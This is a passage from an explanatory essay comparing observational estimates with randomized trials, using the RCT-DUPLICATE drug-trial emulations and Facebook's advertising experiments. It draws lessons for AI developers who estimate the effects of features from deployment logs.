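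### Thirty-two drug trials and their imitations

Wang, Schneeweiss and colleagues tested trial emulation on a larger scale in the RCT-DUPLICATE project, using American insurance records to imitate 32 drug trials (*Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, 2023). They registered the plan for each emulation in advance.

The trials' results had a correlation of 0.82 with the results of the studies that imitated them using insurance records. In 66% of cases, the imitation's estimate fell within the trial's 95% confidence interval. Even an exact repeat of a trial, with the same number of people, would produce an estimate within the first trial's interval only about 83% of the time, so perfect agreement isn't a fair standard.

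How well the records could reproduce the trial made a large difference:

| Trials | Correlation | Estimates within the trial's interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 0.82 | 66% |
| 16 that the records could imitate closely | 0.93 | 88% |
| 16 that they could not | 0.53 | 50% |

The researchers made this split after the main analysis, so the 88% may be somewhat too high. They had also left out trials that they clearly couldn't imitate with insurance records. But the reasons for the poor matches are plausible. Heyard, Held and colleagues (2024) traced most of the variation to three differences between the trials and ordinary care. Some trials started treatment in hospital, where insurance records don't show individual drugs. Others made patients stop a drug they were already taking, which doctors would seldom do. And some of the drugs worked slowly, while ordinary patients often stopped taking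 them early.

In these cases, the insurance records and the trial measured somewhat different effects, so better adjustment for age or illness wouldn't have helped. The coding studies have a similar problem, because no statistical adjustment can convert pull requests per month into hours per task.

### Facebook's advertising experiments

Facebook's records resemble an AI developer's logs more closely than insurance records do. The company knows in detail what its users do on its service, and its own software influences what they see. It also runs trials in which it withholds an ad from a randomly chosen group, so researchers can check whether the logs alone would have given the right answer.

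Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues made this comparison for 15 advertising campaigns in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (2019). They had about 500 million observations of users, but the observational methods often gave the wrong answer. In *Close Enough?* (2023), Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer repeated the comparison with 663 experiments and more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user. For the observational estimates, they ignored the group from which Facebook had withheld the ad and compared people who saw it with similar people who didn't. The table gives the median increase attributed to the ads.

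| Outcome | Randomized trial | Logs, adjusted with machine learning | Logs, with similar users matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as visiting a web page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Intermediate steps | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late steps, such as buying something | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Even the better method estimated a median effect on late steps nearly five times as large as the trials did. If an ad has to raise sales by 15% to break even, an advertiser relying on that method would keep paying for an ad that loses money.

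The errors arose because Facebook shows ads to people it expects to respond, and because people who spend more time online both see more ads and buy more things. Thousands of facts about a user's past couldn't fully predict what that person would do on a particular day. A developer who studies whether long conversations make people lonelier faces the same difficulty. The logs may show that a user talked to the assistant until three in the morning without showing that he had just lost his job, which could explain both the long conversation and his loneliness.

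### When observational estimates came close

PRAIM had far fewer facts about each woman than Facebook had about each user, yet its adjusted estimate was closer to a trial's. Eisemann and colleagues had recorded the few facts that largely determined whether radiologists used AI. For an AI developer, this is a reason to use deployment data when a known rule or a few recorded facts determine who gets a feature, but not when users choose the feature because of their mood or circumstances.

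In the other successful comparisons, researchers began tracking people when they started a treatment, kept tracking those who stopped, and measured the same outcome as the trial. Close matches in RCT-DUPLICATE also required the treatment to be similar in both settings. An AI developer can meet these conditions by recording when each user gained access to a feature and which version they had, and deciding in advance how to measure the outcome.

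| Condition | Where it held | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| The records show what decided who was exposed | PRAIM, for the most part | Facebook's ads; time spent with ChatGPT |
| Counting begins when exposure begins | The reanalysis of hormone therapy | Comparisons of long-term hormone users with women who never took hormones |
| Both studies measure the same outcome | Breast cancers found at screening | Hours per coding task and pull requests per month |
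| The treatment is the same in both | The closer half of RCT-DUPLICATE | Drugs that trials started in hospital |

Even when all four conditions hold, a small effect is harder to trust than a large one. A bias of 10% would hardly change the finding that RotaShield multiplied the risk of bowel obstruction more than twentyfold, but it could account for most of a 14% increase in pull requests.

A developer can also check its own logs against a trial, as Facebook did. Suppose the health assistant's company has run an A/B test in which a random half of users could turn on medication reminders, and some of them did. An analyst could ignore the other half, compare people who turned the reminders on with similar people who didn't, and see whether the answer matches the trial's. If this comparison overstates the benefit fivefold, the company shouldn't trust the same method for a feature it never randomized.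 A good match would be encouraging, but only for features that people choose for similar reasons. A match for medication reminders might not carry over to a companion voice, for example, because people may turn on reminders because they are well organized and a companion voice because they are lonely.
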